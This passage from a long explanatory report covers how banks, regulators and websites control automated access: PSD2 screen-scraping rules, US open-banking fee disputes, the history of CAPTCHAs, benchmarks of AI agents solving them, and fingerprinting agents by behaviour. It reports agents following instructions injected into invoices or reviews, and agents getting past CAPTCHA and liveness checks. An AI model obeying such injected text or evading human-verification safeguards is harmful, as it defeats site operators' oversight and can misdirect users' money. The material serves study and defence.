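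Invoices also come from strangers, and an AI agent might follow instructions written in one, such as "pay this to our new account instead". A scripted bot can at worst copy that sentence into a comment box. Segregation of duties therefore matters more for agents than it did for scripts, since an agent that can't approve payments can't send the money even if it tries to follow the instruction.

### The same agent on someone else's website

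The company could govern its invoice bot because it controlled the machine, the account and the bot. When a consumer's agent visits an online shop, the shop does not fully control any of the three.

The shop has the least control over the bot itself. The agent's provider builds it and can replace the model overnight, without giving the shop a chance to test the new version. The machine belongs to the customer or the provider, so the shop can't install a logger on it or see what else the agent is reading. The shop can suspend the account, but the customer and the agent share it, as they would in a company where all the bots used the clerks' accounts.

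Companies' own bots ran into the same limits whenever they used other organizations' websites, as many did to fetch invoices from suppliers or file forms on government portals. The company running the bot still had its credential vault and logs, but the website's operator saw only a login. RPA controls protected the company that ran the bot, and they protected other organizations' websites only as far as that company chose.

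SAP had some power over bots it couldn't see because its customers were large companies that had signed contracts, paid licence fees and could be identified and sued. An online shop has terms of use and perhaps a million customers, and suing most of them would cost more than the shop could recover. The agent's provider is a more promising target, if there is one.

A shop could offer customers a second login for their agents, much like a bot account, with a spending limit and no access to saved addresses. A careful customer might want one. But a shop can only invite customers to use the second login, whereas an employer can order staff to use bot accounts, and an agent that has the customer's main password doesn't need it. European law later set a stricter requirement for firms that logged in to banks as the banks' customers.

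## Bank screen scraping and the European rules written for it

Budgeting and payment firms used to log in to online banking with their customers' usernames and passwords, and some still do. Once logged in, often overnight, the firm's program copied the customer's balance and recent transactions into a database, a practice known as screen scraping. In the United States, Yodlee, founded in 1999, collected people's balances from many banks' websites, and the budgeting service Mint made the practice popular after 2007.

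The German payment service Sofort also moved money. A customer who chose Sofort at an online checkout typed their banking login into Sofort's page. Sofort logged in to the bank, filled in a transfer to the shop and asked the customer for the bank's one-time code. It then confirmed the order to the shop, which could send the goods without waiting days for the money. A computer-use agent could pay in much the same way, but without the separate script Sofort needed for each bank's pages.

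### Why banks objected and customers carried on

Sharing a bank password caused the problems that OAuth was designed to solve, but with people's money at stake. A bank could not reliably tell a scraper from a thief who had the customer's password, and one break-in at a scraping firm could expose customers of many banks. If money went missing, the bank and the firm could blame each other. Customers also had to ignore years of advice from their banks never to type their password into anyone else's website.

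The firms replied that the data belonged to the customers and that most banks offered no other way to get it. A small firm could not negotiate with thousands of banks, many of which sold competing products. Customers liked seeing all their accounts on one page, and Sofort let people without a credit card shop online.

The firms' argument about competition had merit. German banks' standard terms forbade customers to enter their PINs and one-time codes on other companies' sites, while the banks ran their own checkout service, giropay. In July 2016 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, decided that these terms broke competition law and did not accept security as a justification.

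### Licences instead of contracts

By then the EU had a new law on the subject, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), in force since January 2016. The European Banking Authority (EBA) helps write the detailed rules and coordinates national supervisors. In its advice on a later review, EBA (2022) explains that PSD2 brought two new services under regulation. Account information services read a customer's accounts, as Mint did, and payment initiation services order payments from them, as Sofort did.

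A firm that wants to offer either service must apply to a national supervisor and carry insurance. If it initiates payments, it also needs at least €50,000 in starting capital. It may then serve any customer who consents. A bank can refuse it access only on evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent use, and must report the refusal to the supervisor. The bank refunds the customer for any payment the customer did not authorise, and can recover the money from the firm if the firm was at fault.

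PSD2 also forbids banks from making access depend on a contract with the firm. Some platforms take the position that an AI agent needs the platform's consent as well as the user's, which is called double authorisation. PSD2 rejected that position for payment accounts, but it requires the firm to have the supervisor's approval as well as the customer's consent.

### How a budgeting app gets in

The technical rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), most of which has applied since 14 September 2019. They work as follows for an app that shows a customer's current account.

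The app's operator identifies itself with a qualified certificate, an electronic credential from an issuer that EU governments supervise. Under Article 34, the certificate contains the operator's authorisation number, its role (such as account information or payment initiation) and the name of its supervisor. Like an API key, the certificate identifies the operator, but banks do not issue it, so the operator does not have to register with each one.

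The customer then proves their identity to the bank with at least two of the following: something they know, something they have and something they are. After that, Article 10a lets the app read the balance and the last 90 days of transactions for 180 days before the bank has to check the customer's identity again. The bank may check sooner only if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access. Article 36 requires the bank to supply the same account information that the customer would see, except sensitive payment data. The app may access only the accounts that the customer has designated.

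Payments need a narrower permission. Under Article 5, the customer must see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code works only for that combination. A firm with approval to send €40 to a shop cannot use it to send €400 or to pay somebody else. Banks may skip the check for some payments, including those of up to €30 until those payments reach a cumulative limit.

Article 31 lets the bank choose how licensed firms connect. It can build a dedicated interface, in practice an API, or let the firms use its customers' interface. A bank that builds an API must keep it as available and as fast as the customers' interface, and must not use it to create obstacles. Article 32's examples of possible obstacles include extra registrations and extra checks of the customer's consent. Article 30 also requires the bank to provide free documentation and a place to test. Except in an emergency,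 the bank must give three months' notice before making technical changes, a warning that developers of office bots rarely got.

### Scraping as the fallback

Fintech firms feared that banks would build poor APIs and then block them from the banks' customer websites. In 2017 a coalition of these firms campaigned to keep direct access, while the banks and the EBA opposed a right to fall back on those websites. The Commission kept the right but let banks qualify for an exemption from it.

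Under the compromise in Article 33, firms may presume that the API is down if five requests in a row get no reply within 30 seconds. They may then use the customer interface until the bank restores the API to the required standard. The bank must still be able to identify firms that use the customer interface. The firms must take only the data they need for the service, log what they access, tell the bank, and justify their use of the interface to their supervisor on request.

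To get an exemption, a bank needs an API that meets the performance rules, that firms have tested to their satisfaction, and that they have used widely for at least three months. The bank must also have fixed any problems promptly. If the API fails the performance rules or the bank fails to fix problems promptly for more than two consecutive weeks, the supervisor must revoke the exemption, and the bank must build the fallback within two months. A question to the EBA about exactly when supervisors must revoke an exemption suggests that the wording left some doubt.

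The fallback gave banks a reason to maintain their APIs, because otherwise they had to let firms back into the website. It also let a firm use the customer's pages without pretending to be the customer. People often treat the two as one practice and call it screen scraping.

### Four times a day

Under Article 36(5), an account information service may fetch data whenever the customer actively requests it, for example by opening the app. Otherwise, it may do so at most four times in 24 hours, unless it agrees a higher number with the bank and the customer consents. The limit is also a guarantee, because under the article services "shall be able to access" the data that often.

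It isn't obvious what counts toward the limit of four background requests a day. One question submitted to the EBA was whether reading the balance and the transaction history in one session counts as one access or two. Revolut applies the limit separately to each account, each type of request and each consent, according to its developer guide, *Usage and limits*. An app that follows the balance and transactions of two accounts can therefore make 16 background requests a day, and more if a long list of transactions doesn't fit in one reply. Revolut also caps each application at 100 requests a second.

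The bank cannot see whether the customer is looking at the app. Under the Berlin Group standard, which many European banks use for their APIs, the firm includes the customer's IP address only when the customer has actively made the request. The bank has to trust the firm to report this truthfully. A licensed firm has a good reason not to lie, because its supervisor can take away its licence.

### What happened after 2019

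Many banks' APIs were disappointing at first. In June 2020 the EBA published an opinion on practices that counted as obstacles, such as making customers type in their account number or authenticate twice for a single payment. The problems persisted, and in February 2021 the EBA told national supervisors to act against banks that had not removed the obstacles by the end of April. It mentioned fines and loss of the exemption as possible measures.

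Repeated identity checks were another problem. The original rules let banks skip the check for 90 days at a time but did not require them to. Some banks made customers prove their identity almost every time an app accessed their account, which made budgeting apps close to useless. A 2022 amendment made the exemption mandatory for access through account information services and extended it to 180 days.

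The current quality of the APIs is hard to express in one number. Article 32 requires each bank to publish quarterly figures on its API's availability and performance alongside those for its customer interface. But each bank publishes them on its own website, and customers may still get stuck at the login step even when the API is fast.

Scraping continued under PSD2, which covers only payment accounts. Most mortgages, pensions and investments fall outside it, so a firm that wants to display them may still need the customer's password. Even for payment accounts, the law regulated the use of customer pages but did not ban it.

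The Payment Services Regulation (PSR) and a third directive, PSD3, are nearly complete and will replace PSD2. The Commission's original 2023 proposal would have required most banks to offer an API and freed them from maintaining a permanent fallback. It would also have given customers a dashboard to see and withdraw each firm's access. The final agreed texts appeared on 23 April 2026, and Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) lists tighter rules on access to payment accounts among the changes.

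The European Parliament's economic committee approved the agreed PSR in May by 50 votes to 2, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. A few days later, Berryman (2026) noted in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that Parliament still had to hold its second reading before signature and publication. PwC Legal's *EU's new payments framework* (2026) says that both laws will apply 21 months after they enter into force. The current rules, including the four-times-a-day limit, will therefore probably last until at least autumn 2028.

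### The American dispute over fees

The United States moved much of its financial data traffic to APIs without a binding rule. The Financial Data Exchange (FDX), an industry body that writes technical standards for sharing financial data, says that most data-sharing connections in North America now use APIs with access tokens (*Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards*, FDX, 2026). Banks and fintech firms agreed on the technology more easily than on who should pay for it.

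Section 1033 of a 2010 law requires banks to give consumers their transaction data on request. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a detailed rule in October 2024. The rule required banks to build systems for sharing data, imposed duties on firms that received the data, and generally banned access fees, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) recounts. Banks sued immediately. Under new leadership, the CFPB told the court in 2025 that its own rule exceeded its powers, and the court blocked enforcement, according to Venkataraman in *Building AI Agents for Open Banking While the 1033 Rule Is Enjoined*.

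Part of the argument is about who may ask for the data. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* points out that the statute extends the right to consumers' "agents, trustees, or representatives". "Agent" here has its legal meaning of someone with authority to act for another. In comments to the CFPB, the Consumer Bankers Association argued that data aggregators, the intermediaries between banks and apps, do not qualify because they have a business relationship with the consumer and often make money from the data. FDATA, a trade association of fintech firms and data platforms, wanted a broad definition and no fees. It said no open banking regime in the world lets banks charge for access the consumer has authorised.

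Before the outcome was known, JPMorgan Chase sent aggregators price lists in July 2025 that added up to hundreds of millions of dollars, with higher charges for payments companies, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access* (2025). Plaid, one of the largest aggregators, agreed to pay in September. Reuters' *JPMorgan secures deals with fintech aggregators over fees to access data* (2025) reports that Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya had also signed by mid-November. The contracts cover more than 95% of the data requests on the bank's systems, according to The MortgagePoint's *JPMorgan Chase, Fintechs Agree on Data Payments* (2025). A JPMorgan spokesman said "the free market worked," but the deals were between a very large bank and a few aggregators that could hardly do without its customers.

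In August 2026 the CFPB sent a replacement rule to the White House for review without publishing the text. The bureau had reportedly considered letting banks charge for requests after they had met a certain number for free (PYMNTS, *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*, 2026). Banks would then charge for requests above a limit instead of refusing them. Experts expected either the banks or the fintech firms to sue, depending on the fees (Berry, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, 2026).

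Fees could also bring scraping back. If a bank charges for API requests but not for visits to its website, a firm can save money by having a computer-use agent read the site instead.

### Applying the model to AI agents

Several lawyers and industry groups have applied this model to AI agents that handle money. Taylor Wessing's *Agentic AI in payments* (2026) argues that PSD2 is technologically neutral and generally covers agents that make payments for customers, so a company that enables such payments generally needs a licence. Ashurst, another law firm, considers it unsettled whether an agent's provider needs authorisation as a payment initiation service. Freshfields (2026) notes that agents can already start payments through open banking, and that some payment platforms admit only registered agents.

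In North America the proposals are less settled. In July 2026 FDATA (2026) published a white paper on agents that can act on an account as well as read it. The paper proposes applying existing duties of loyalty, care and disclosure to these agents in proportion to their discretion, according to The Paypers' *FDATA calls for agentic fintech governance framework*. FDX's slides from the same month, *Agentic AI & Open Finance* (2026), still list "the 'front door' vs. screen-scraping" as an open question, along with how to identify and trace agents.

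The European rules fit a cloud agent fairly well. Its provider logs in from its own servers and reads the account, much as Yodlee did, and a supervisor can require it to have a licence and a certificate. A local agent is harder to classify. People have long managed their bank accounts with accounting software on their own computers, and supplying that software does not obviously make its developer an account information service. But many local agents send screenshots to a model on the provider's servers, so the provider still receives the customer's balance. If the agent works in the customer's open session without presenting a certificate, the bank sees only the customer, as it did before PSD2.

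The four-times-a-day limit would also need rethinking. A customer might tell an agent on Monday to keep the current account above €500 all week. It is unclear whether the customer is still "actively requesting" the balance when the agent checks it at 3 a.m. on Thursday. If not, the agent can check only four times a day, which may be too few to catch an overdraft.

Of these rules, payment approval applies best to AI agents. A bank that shows the payee and the amount on the customer's phone can stop an agent from paying the wrong person, even if the bank doesn't know an agent is involved. This protection fails if the agent can also operate the phone, or if the customer approves without reading.

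PSD2 is probably the best evidence that a law can restore the three controls that screen access weakens. Banks can identify a licensed firm, limit it to a defined permission and count its requests separately from the customer's. But this took years of work and depended on conditions that banking already met. Banks had supervisors who could also license the new firms. Transaction lists are similar from bank to bank, so a few API standards could serve thousands of banks. The law also required banks to offer a working alternative to screen scraping, though they still had to be pushed to provide it.

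An online shop has no such supervisor, and nobody requires it to offer agents an API. A law that made agents identify themselves without imposing a matching duty on shops would make it easier for shops to turn agents away, which would put honest providers at a disadvantage. Most websites have no licence to check, so they have had to work out for themselves whether a visitor is a person, and for years they did this by setting a puzzle.

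## CAPTCHAs, from distorted text to device checks

In 1997 AltaVista, then a major search engine, introduced the first known puzzle for telling people from programs. Programs were flooding its form for submitting web addresses, and the puzzle cut this spam by 95%, according to United Nations University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI*. In 2000 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University named such puzzles CAPTCHAs, for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In a CAPTCHA the judge is a machine, whereas in Alan Turing's original test a person questions a hidden partner and judges whether it is a machine.

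### A test that rests on an unsolved problem

In 2003, Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford defined a CAPTCHA as a program that generates and grades tests that most people can pass but current computer programs cannot. They borrowed the reasoning from cryptography, where a cipher may be safe only because nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers. A CAPTCHA is likewise safe only while nobody can write a program to do a task that AI researchers agree is hard, such as reading badly distorted words.

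The formal version has three thresholds. At least a share α of people must each pass with a probability above β. Any program that passes with a probability above η must be convertible into a solution to the underlying AI problem. A website owner wants α and β to be high and η to be low. Von Ahn and his colleagues saw a benefit whether or not the test held, because an attacker who broke it would have advanced AI research. They also wanted the test's code and data to be public, with only the random choices behind each puzzle kept secret, so that nobody could beat the test just by stealing the code.

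The theory is only about telling people from programs, but in practice a solved CAPTCHA answered three questions for a website:

- Is a human present?
- Is this visitor cheap to multiply?
- Does the account's owner want this action?

A CAPTCHA that takes a person ten seconds to solve stops one spammer from opening a million email accounts. When someone solved a CAPTCHA in a logged-in session, that person was usually the account's owner, doing something they meant to do.

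### Distorted text and image grids

Early CAPTCHAs showed warped letters. As text-recognition software improved, websites warped the letters further, until people struggled to read them too. In a test by the research firm Baymard Institute, cited by United Nations University, 1,027 people got 8.66% of text CAPTCHAs wrong on the first attempt, and nearly 30% when capital letters mattered.

Google bought the CAPTCHA service reCAPTCHA in 2009 and later switched it to grids of photographs in which users had to click every bus or traffic light. These worked until programs could recognise street objects reliably. In 2024 researchers used off-the-shelf software to solve the grids of reCAPTCHA's second version with a 100% success rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan* (2026).

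United Nations University has since tested AI software on its own websites. The software passed the image grids, though sometimes only after several attempts. The most effective defence in the test was Google's tracking of how often one network address solves puzzles. After too many quick successes, Google sets harder puzzles or blocks the address.

### Paid solvers and excluded users

Attackers did not need better software to get past CAPTCHAs, because they could pay people to solve them. Commercial services employ workers to do this all day. This is consistent with the 2003 theory, since a human does solve the puzzle. But the worker knows nothing about the account and solves puzzles for whoever pays, so a correct answer shows only that the visitor was willing to spend a little money. Software now competes with these workers on price. According to United Nations University, solving puzzles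 with online AI services cost more than hiring people, but a model on a laptop needs only electricity.

CAPTCHAs also kept out legitimate users. Blind users can't see an image grid, and the audio versions are heavily distorted. In a 2010 Stanford study, audio CAPTCHAs took 28.4 seconds to solve on average, compared with 9.8 seconds for visual ones, and up to half of users gave up on the audio version. People with tremors have trouble with small tiles and sliders, and people with dyslexia or ADHD may struggle with ambiguous instructions under time pressure.

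Websites also lost customers who had no disability. In a case from 2011, a company replaced the CAPTCHA on its sign-up form with hidden checks, and the share of visitors who completed the form rose from 48% to 64%. That was a single form, but it suggests why shops disliked putting a puzzle before the checkout. A blind customer may use an agent because the shop's pages are hard to navigate, and a CAPTCHA can then stop both the customer and the agent.

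### Scores in the background

The third version of reCAPTCHA uses signals such as mouse movements, instead of a puzzle, to score how likely each visitor is to be human. The website decides how to handle low scores. Turnstile, which the network company Cloudflare launched in 2022, inspects the browser and has it solve small cryptographic puzzles. According to Kaspersky's *AI beat CAPTCHA. What's next?*, visitors do nothing or tick a box.

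Newer CAPTCHA systems no longer depend on a task that only people can do. Some assign a score that estimates how likely a visitor is to be human. Others require the visitor's device to solve a cryptographic puzzle, which takes too little computing time for one shopper to notice but may add up for a program making millions of requests.

Errors in these estimates can let software through and block people. In 2025 an OpenAI agent clicked through a Cloudflare "I am not a robot" check while narrating each step, according to Tom's Hardware. United Nations University's software also got past Turnstile on a contact form without triggering a visible challenge. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, complains that people who use a private window or a VPN (a service that hides their network address) meet block pages and endless CAPTCHAs. Privacy protections remove the signals the scores rely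 on, so people who use them look like bots. United Nations University reports that the French data protection authority has also objected to how much personal data reCAPTCHA used for purposes other than security.

### Evidence from the device

Device attestation gives a website firmer evidence. Apple introduced a version called Private Access Tokens in 2022. Hardware in the phone or computer lets Apple confirm that the device is genuine and runs approved software. The user then receives a limited batch of one-time tokens, and the browser sends one to a website when needed. The website can check that the token is valid but can't link it to the user's other visits. Cloudflare accepts these tokens from Safari users and lets them skip the CAPTCHA.

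Device attestation checks that a visitor is using a genuine device. This makes visitors expensive to fake in bulk, because a spammer can make a thousand email addresses in an afternoon but can't make a thousand iPhones. However, attestation is poor evidence that a visitor is human, because an agent running locally also uses a genuine device.

Google proposed a more intrusive scheme, Web Environment Integrity, and abandoned it in 2023. It would have certified the browser as well as the device and operating system. Mozilla argues that websites could then have admitted only approved browsers, which would have made it virtually impossible to build a new one. Mozilla also objects to Apple's tokens, because their wide use would make web access depend on expensive hardware from a few manufacturers.

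Mozilla competes with both companies, so it has an interest in the argument. But Cloudflare, which uses Apple's tokens, shares the worry. Its *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) proposes that anyone should be able to build their own device or browser and still reach the web. Cloudflare writes that "we should stop" if attestation from particular manufacturers becomes the only workable signal.

### Google's QR codes and hand gestures

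On 22 April 2026 Google launched Fraud Defense, a service that classifies visitors as people, bots or AI agents. reCAPTCHA remains its core, and Google moved existing reCAPTCHA customers to it automatically at the same price (Zhen, 2026, *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*). Websites that use it can see how much agent traffic they get and write rules to allow or block it by risk score, type of automation or agent identity, including identity proved by signed requests.

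If an agent's behaviour looks fraudulent, the website can require a human to scan a QR code with a phone. Zhen and Hamilton (2025), in *Enabling a safe agentic web with reCAPTCHA*, present this check as evidence "that a unique human is present". They reason that software can't affordably fake a unique person using a unique piece of hardware. That is plausible for large-scale fraud, but one person can own several phones, so the check doesn't quite prove that each scan comes from a different person.

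The check requires a fairly recent iPhone or iPad, or an Android device with an up-to-date copy of Google Play Services, Google's background software. Phones whose owners have removed Google's software therefore fail, as Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) pointed out in May. Google describes the check as an experimental preview on its support page, and offers visual and audio puzzles to people who can't complete it. The puzzles keep the check from shutting out people without a suitable phone, but they also limit what it can achieve, because an agent that can solve them may not need a phone.

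In June 2026 Google began testing another way to check that a user is human, which asks the user to wave or hold up a palm in front of a camera. Software extracts the positions of 21 points on the hand from the video. Biometric Update's *Google brings liveness detection to anti-bot verification* classes this as a liveness test, which tries to confirm that a living person is in front of the camera. Tom's Hardware reported that within days testers had passed it with no live person there. The trial was limited, so Google may yet fix the flaw.

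The privacy terms are also confusing. Google Cloud's *Hand gesture verification* says Google deletes the videos after the check and never links them to anyone's identity, but also that Google uses and stores the information it collects under its general privacy policy. Android Authority's *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA* (2026) found it unclear whether Google keeps any data. People who can't make the gestures get the older visual and audio puzzles here too.

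### How agents perform on the puzzles

Researchers who test web agents usually leave out pages with CAPTCHAs, so for years there was little evidence on how agents handled them. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 225 puzzles of 20 types, including sliders, jigsaws, counting tasks and icons to click in order. It leaves out distorted text and simple image classification because basic recognition models could already solve them.

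People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best agent, which combined the Browser Use software with OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40.0%. Agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 25.0%, and one using GPT-4o solved only 5.7%. Each agent went through the puzzle types once, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between agents and people was too large to be due to chance. The runs were also expensive. The o3 agent's cost $66.40, and one with OpenAI's older o1 model cost $94.60 and solved only 5.0%.

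By mid-2026 the best agents were much better. *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"; Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten families of CAPTCHA. An agent saw each page, clicked or dragged, and saw the result, until it submitted an answer or ran out of time or actions. Song and colleagues first used clean pages, then surrounded the puzzles with irrelevant or deceptive content, and tried harder versions of five families. For eight families they also recorded the agent's actions, and accepted a correct answer only if the actions were consistent with properly solving the puzzle.

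| Model | Clean pages | Distracting pages | Harder puzzles | Process also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.2% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 2.5% |
| GLM-5V | 16.2% | 16.2% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
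| Qwen-Max | 9.4% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Distorted text, the oldest form of CAPTCHA, was the easiest, and four of the eight models transcribed all of it correctly. Clicking icons in the right order was much harder, and even Opus 4.6 succeeded only 55.5% of the time on clean pages. Weaker models misread the images, while mid-range models often found the right target but missed it slightly when clicking or dragging.

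Distracting content made less difference than one might expect, and its effect was uneven. GPT-5.4 solved 68.5% of the slider puzzles on clean pages and 100% on distracting ones. The distractions are unlikely to have helped, so some of the differences in the table are probably noise.

Checking the process had a much larger effect. On the same eight families, Opus 4.6's score fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 71.3% to 45.0%. Opus had solved 96.5% of the puzzles that involve restoring scrambled tiles, but none of its solutions passed the process check. Grading how visitors solve a puzzle is useful to a website only if the check accepts nearly all human attempts, and HLL's main results include no scores for people.

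HLL also leaves out much of what real websites do, such as checking a visitor's address and history, so its scores may be higher than agents would achieve on a well-defended website. But Song and colleagues tested models from the spring of 2026 or earlier. Stronger models have appeared since, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the clean-page scores probably understate what agents can do now. It is harder to guess how newer models would do when the process counts, because the best model on clean pages came third on that test.

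### A test that admits language models

Some website operators now want agents to visit but want to keep out simple scripts. A script can submit thousands of junk entries at almost no cost, while an agent has to spend tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, which its provider usually charges for. Xu and Li therefore proposed Proof-of-Agentness in October 2026, a reversed CAPTCHA that checks that a language model is taking part in an interaction.

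Their verifier starts with a story template and a matching question. It fills in names and values at random and calculates the answer from them. The visitor gets only the question and the finished text, which has a median length of about 820 words. For example, the text might indirectly describe the cargoes of several ships, and the question might be which ship carries the most. To answer, the visitor must work out the facts from the prose, which is easy for a language model and hard for a program that matches keywords.

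Eight language models, most of them small and fast, each answered the same 100 questions. They got 772 of the 800 answers right (96.5%) and used an average of 1,647 tokens per question. The models' median response times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. Two simple scripts got 21% and 4% right. Xu and Li suggest screening out questions that a script can answer. Creating a question and checking the answer took the server about a third of a millisecond.

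The main weakness is the low price. If a model costs 50 cents per million tokens, 1,647 tokens cost less than a tenth of a cent. An attacker may be willing to pay that, much as earlier attackers paid human solvers. Xu and Li also acknowledge that a client could use a model to pass the test and then let a script do the rest, which would spread the cost over many actions. More frequent tests would counter this but would also burden honest agents.

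The templates also have to stay secret, because an attacker who knew them could write fixed rules to answer the questions. An attacker could also reconstruct the templates from enough examples, so Xu and Li recommend replacing them from time to time. Von Ahn and his colleagues, by contrast, had wanted their tests to keep working after publication.

They would combine the test with other evidence in a score from 0 to 100. A client gets 100 if it passes the test or presents a verified declaration that it is an agent. Otherwise, the service estimates from the client's behaviour how likely it is to be an agent. Each operation has its own minimum score, so a forum could require a higher score for posting than for reading. Giving a declared agent 100 fits poorly with Xu and Li's own warning that a script can use an authenticated agent's identity.

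### Three questions with different answers

Zhen and Hamilton give an example of why it is no longer enough for a shop to tell humans from bots. When a popular product goes on sale, 10,000 customers might each send an agent to buy one, or one scalper might send 10,000 agents to buy the entire stock for resale. No human is present in either case, and older security systems would treat both as the same attack. But the shop wants the 10,000 customers' business, and the scalper differs from them because he is one buyer using many agents.

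Mozilla argues that websites could often stop asking whether a visitor is human. Most of the harm from bots comes from their numbers, so a site would only need to know that each visitor is subject to a limit and can't escape it by creating new identities. The limit has to depend on something scarce. Apple's tokens use hardware, but a phone number, a paid subscription or an account in good standing could also serve.

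Mozilla, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Shopify are developing a system on this principle called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*. Under Mozilla's design, a VPN company, for example, gives a paying customer's browser a few tokens. At an online shop, the browser exchanges one for a credential that contains an allowance. The shop can raise the allowance if the visitor behaves well and lower it if not, without learning who the visitor is, which company vouched for them or how much allowance is left.

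An agent could use its customer's credential, and the customer would be accountable for what the agent does. Or the agent's provider could vouch for it, if the shop accepts that provider. The shop could give visitors without tokens a CAPTCHA or ask them to create an account.

According to Cloudflare, access to a website can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but no widely used system has yet combined all three for the same user. PACT is an attempt to do so. Manic (2026) reported in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* that it was not live at the end of July 2026. Mozilla's design also still needed a thorough privacy and security analysis.

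Even a working version of PACT would not show a shop whether the account's owner wants a purchase. A thief with a stolen password can be human, act alone and stay within every limit. A customer's own agent can also stay within the limits and still buy the wrong kettle, or follow an instruction hidden in a product review. The European bank rule addresses this problem directly by requiring customers to approve a specific payee and amount. Google's QR check could do something similar if the phone also displayed the order, but Google presents the check only as proof that a human is there.

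People may also scan the code without thinking, because after years of CAPTCHAs they are used to following the instructions. Criminals already exploit this habit with fake CAPTCHAs that lead to malware. The security firm Blackpoint Cyber attributed 58% of identifiable incidents in 2025 to fake CAPTCHAs and similar tricks, according to United Nations University.

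## Telling agents from people by behaviour, and what follows for rate limits

A website can gather evidence about its visitors without setting them a puzzle. Code in the page can read the screen size, fonts, number of processor cores and many other details, which together form a browser fingerprint. It can also record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse, which gives a behavioural fingerprint. Websites have long used both to separate people from simple bots. In 2026 several research groups tested whether these fingerprints can also identify computer-use agents, which work in ordinary browsers.

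### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues, at the University of California, Davis, recorded their seven agents booking flights, shopping and posting to a forum on the test website. Each visitor got a private address on the site, so the researchers knew who produced each recording. Each agent made 1,000 visits, and 56 students supplied 546 sessions on their own computers. The researchers trained a classifier, FP-Agent, on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest. It sorted sessions into eight categories, one for each agent and one for people.

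They report the results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged sessions that deserve the flag, with recall, the share of deserving sessions that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a site has 160 agent sessions and a detector flags 100 sessions, 80 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 is about 0.62 out of a maximum of 1.

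Using browser features alone, FP-Agent scored 0.82. Using behaviour alone it scored 0.999, and using both it made no mistakes.

The score is lower mostly because the classifier had trouble telling one agent from another. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude produced identical browser fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac, so the classifier mixed them up. No agent shared a fingerprint with a student, but the students had brought their own computers. A shop has a harder time telling a customer from a local agent when the two take turns in the same browser.

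Behaviour worked better because automation software skips most of the physical work of using a computer. A person types at uneven intervals, scrolls through the page and moves the pointer across the screen to a button. An automation command specifies only the result, such as text in a box or a click at a point. In the recordings, the agents' text therefore appeared all at once, or much faster and more evenly than the students' typing. Pages moved in jumps, and the pointer appeared at the button without crossing the screen. The agents also differed from one another because each provider had written its own software for carrying out the model's commands.

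None of this depends on how the model thinks. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) likewise traced the difference to the browser-automation tool. A simple script that uses the same tool might therefore look much like an AI agent, and a routine software update could change the pattern.

Wang and colleagues also switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots and had the seven agents repeat the tasks. Cloudflare stopped only Manus. It lists Manus in its directory of verified bots, so it probably recognised Manus because the agent identified itself. The test did not cover Cloudflare's paid products, which may do better.

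### How far to trust the near-perfect scores

The test data contained only about 109 human sessions. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 109 sessions could still have a true error rate of almost 3%. The students were also probably more alike than a shop's customers.

FP-Agent also did worse on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers trained it on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 on behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser features brought it back above 0.93. But the agents ran on the same machines in training and testing, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise those machines.

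Detection by behaviour is also slow. The behavioural score kept improving for about three minutes, by which time most of the agents had finished. With browser features added, the score levelled off after about one minute.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, added evidence from the network connection. Their system, MARK, records the timing of page requests, the exchange that sets up an encrypted connection, the headers a browser sends with each request, and behaviour on the page. They ran six agents 30 times each, recruited 30 people and included three conventional web crawlers for comparison. MARK identified the visitor with 85.7% accuracy from request timing alone, 82.0% from headers and 76.7% from the encryption exchange. It identified every agent and person correctly from behaviour.

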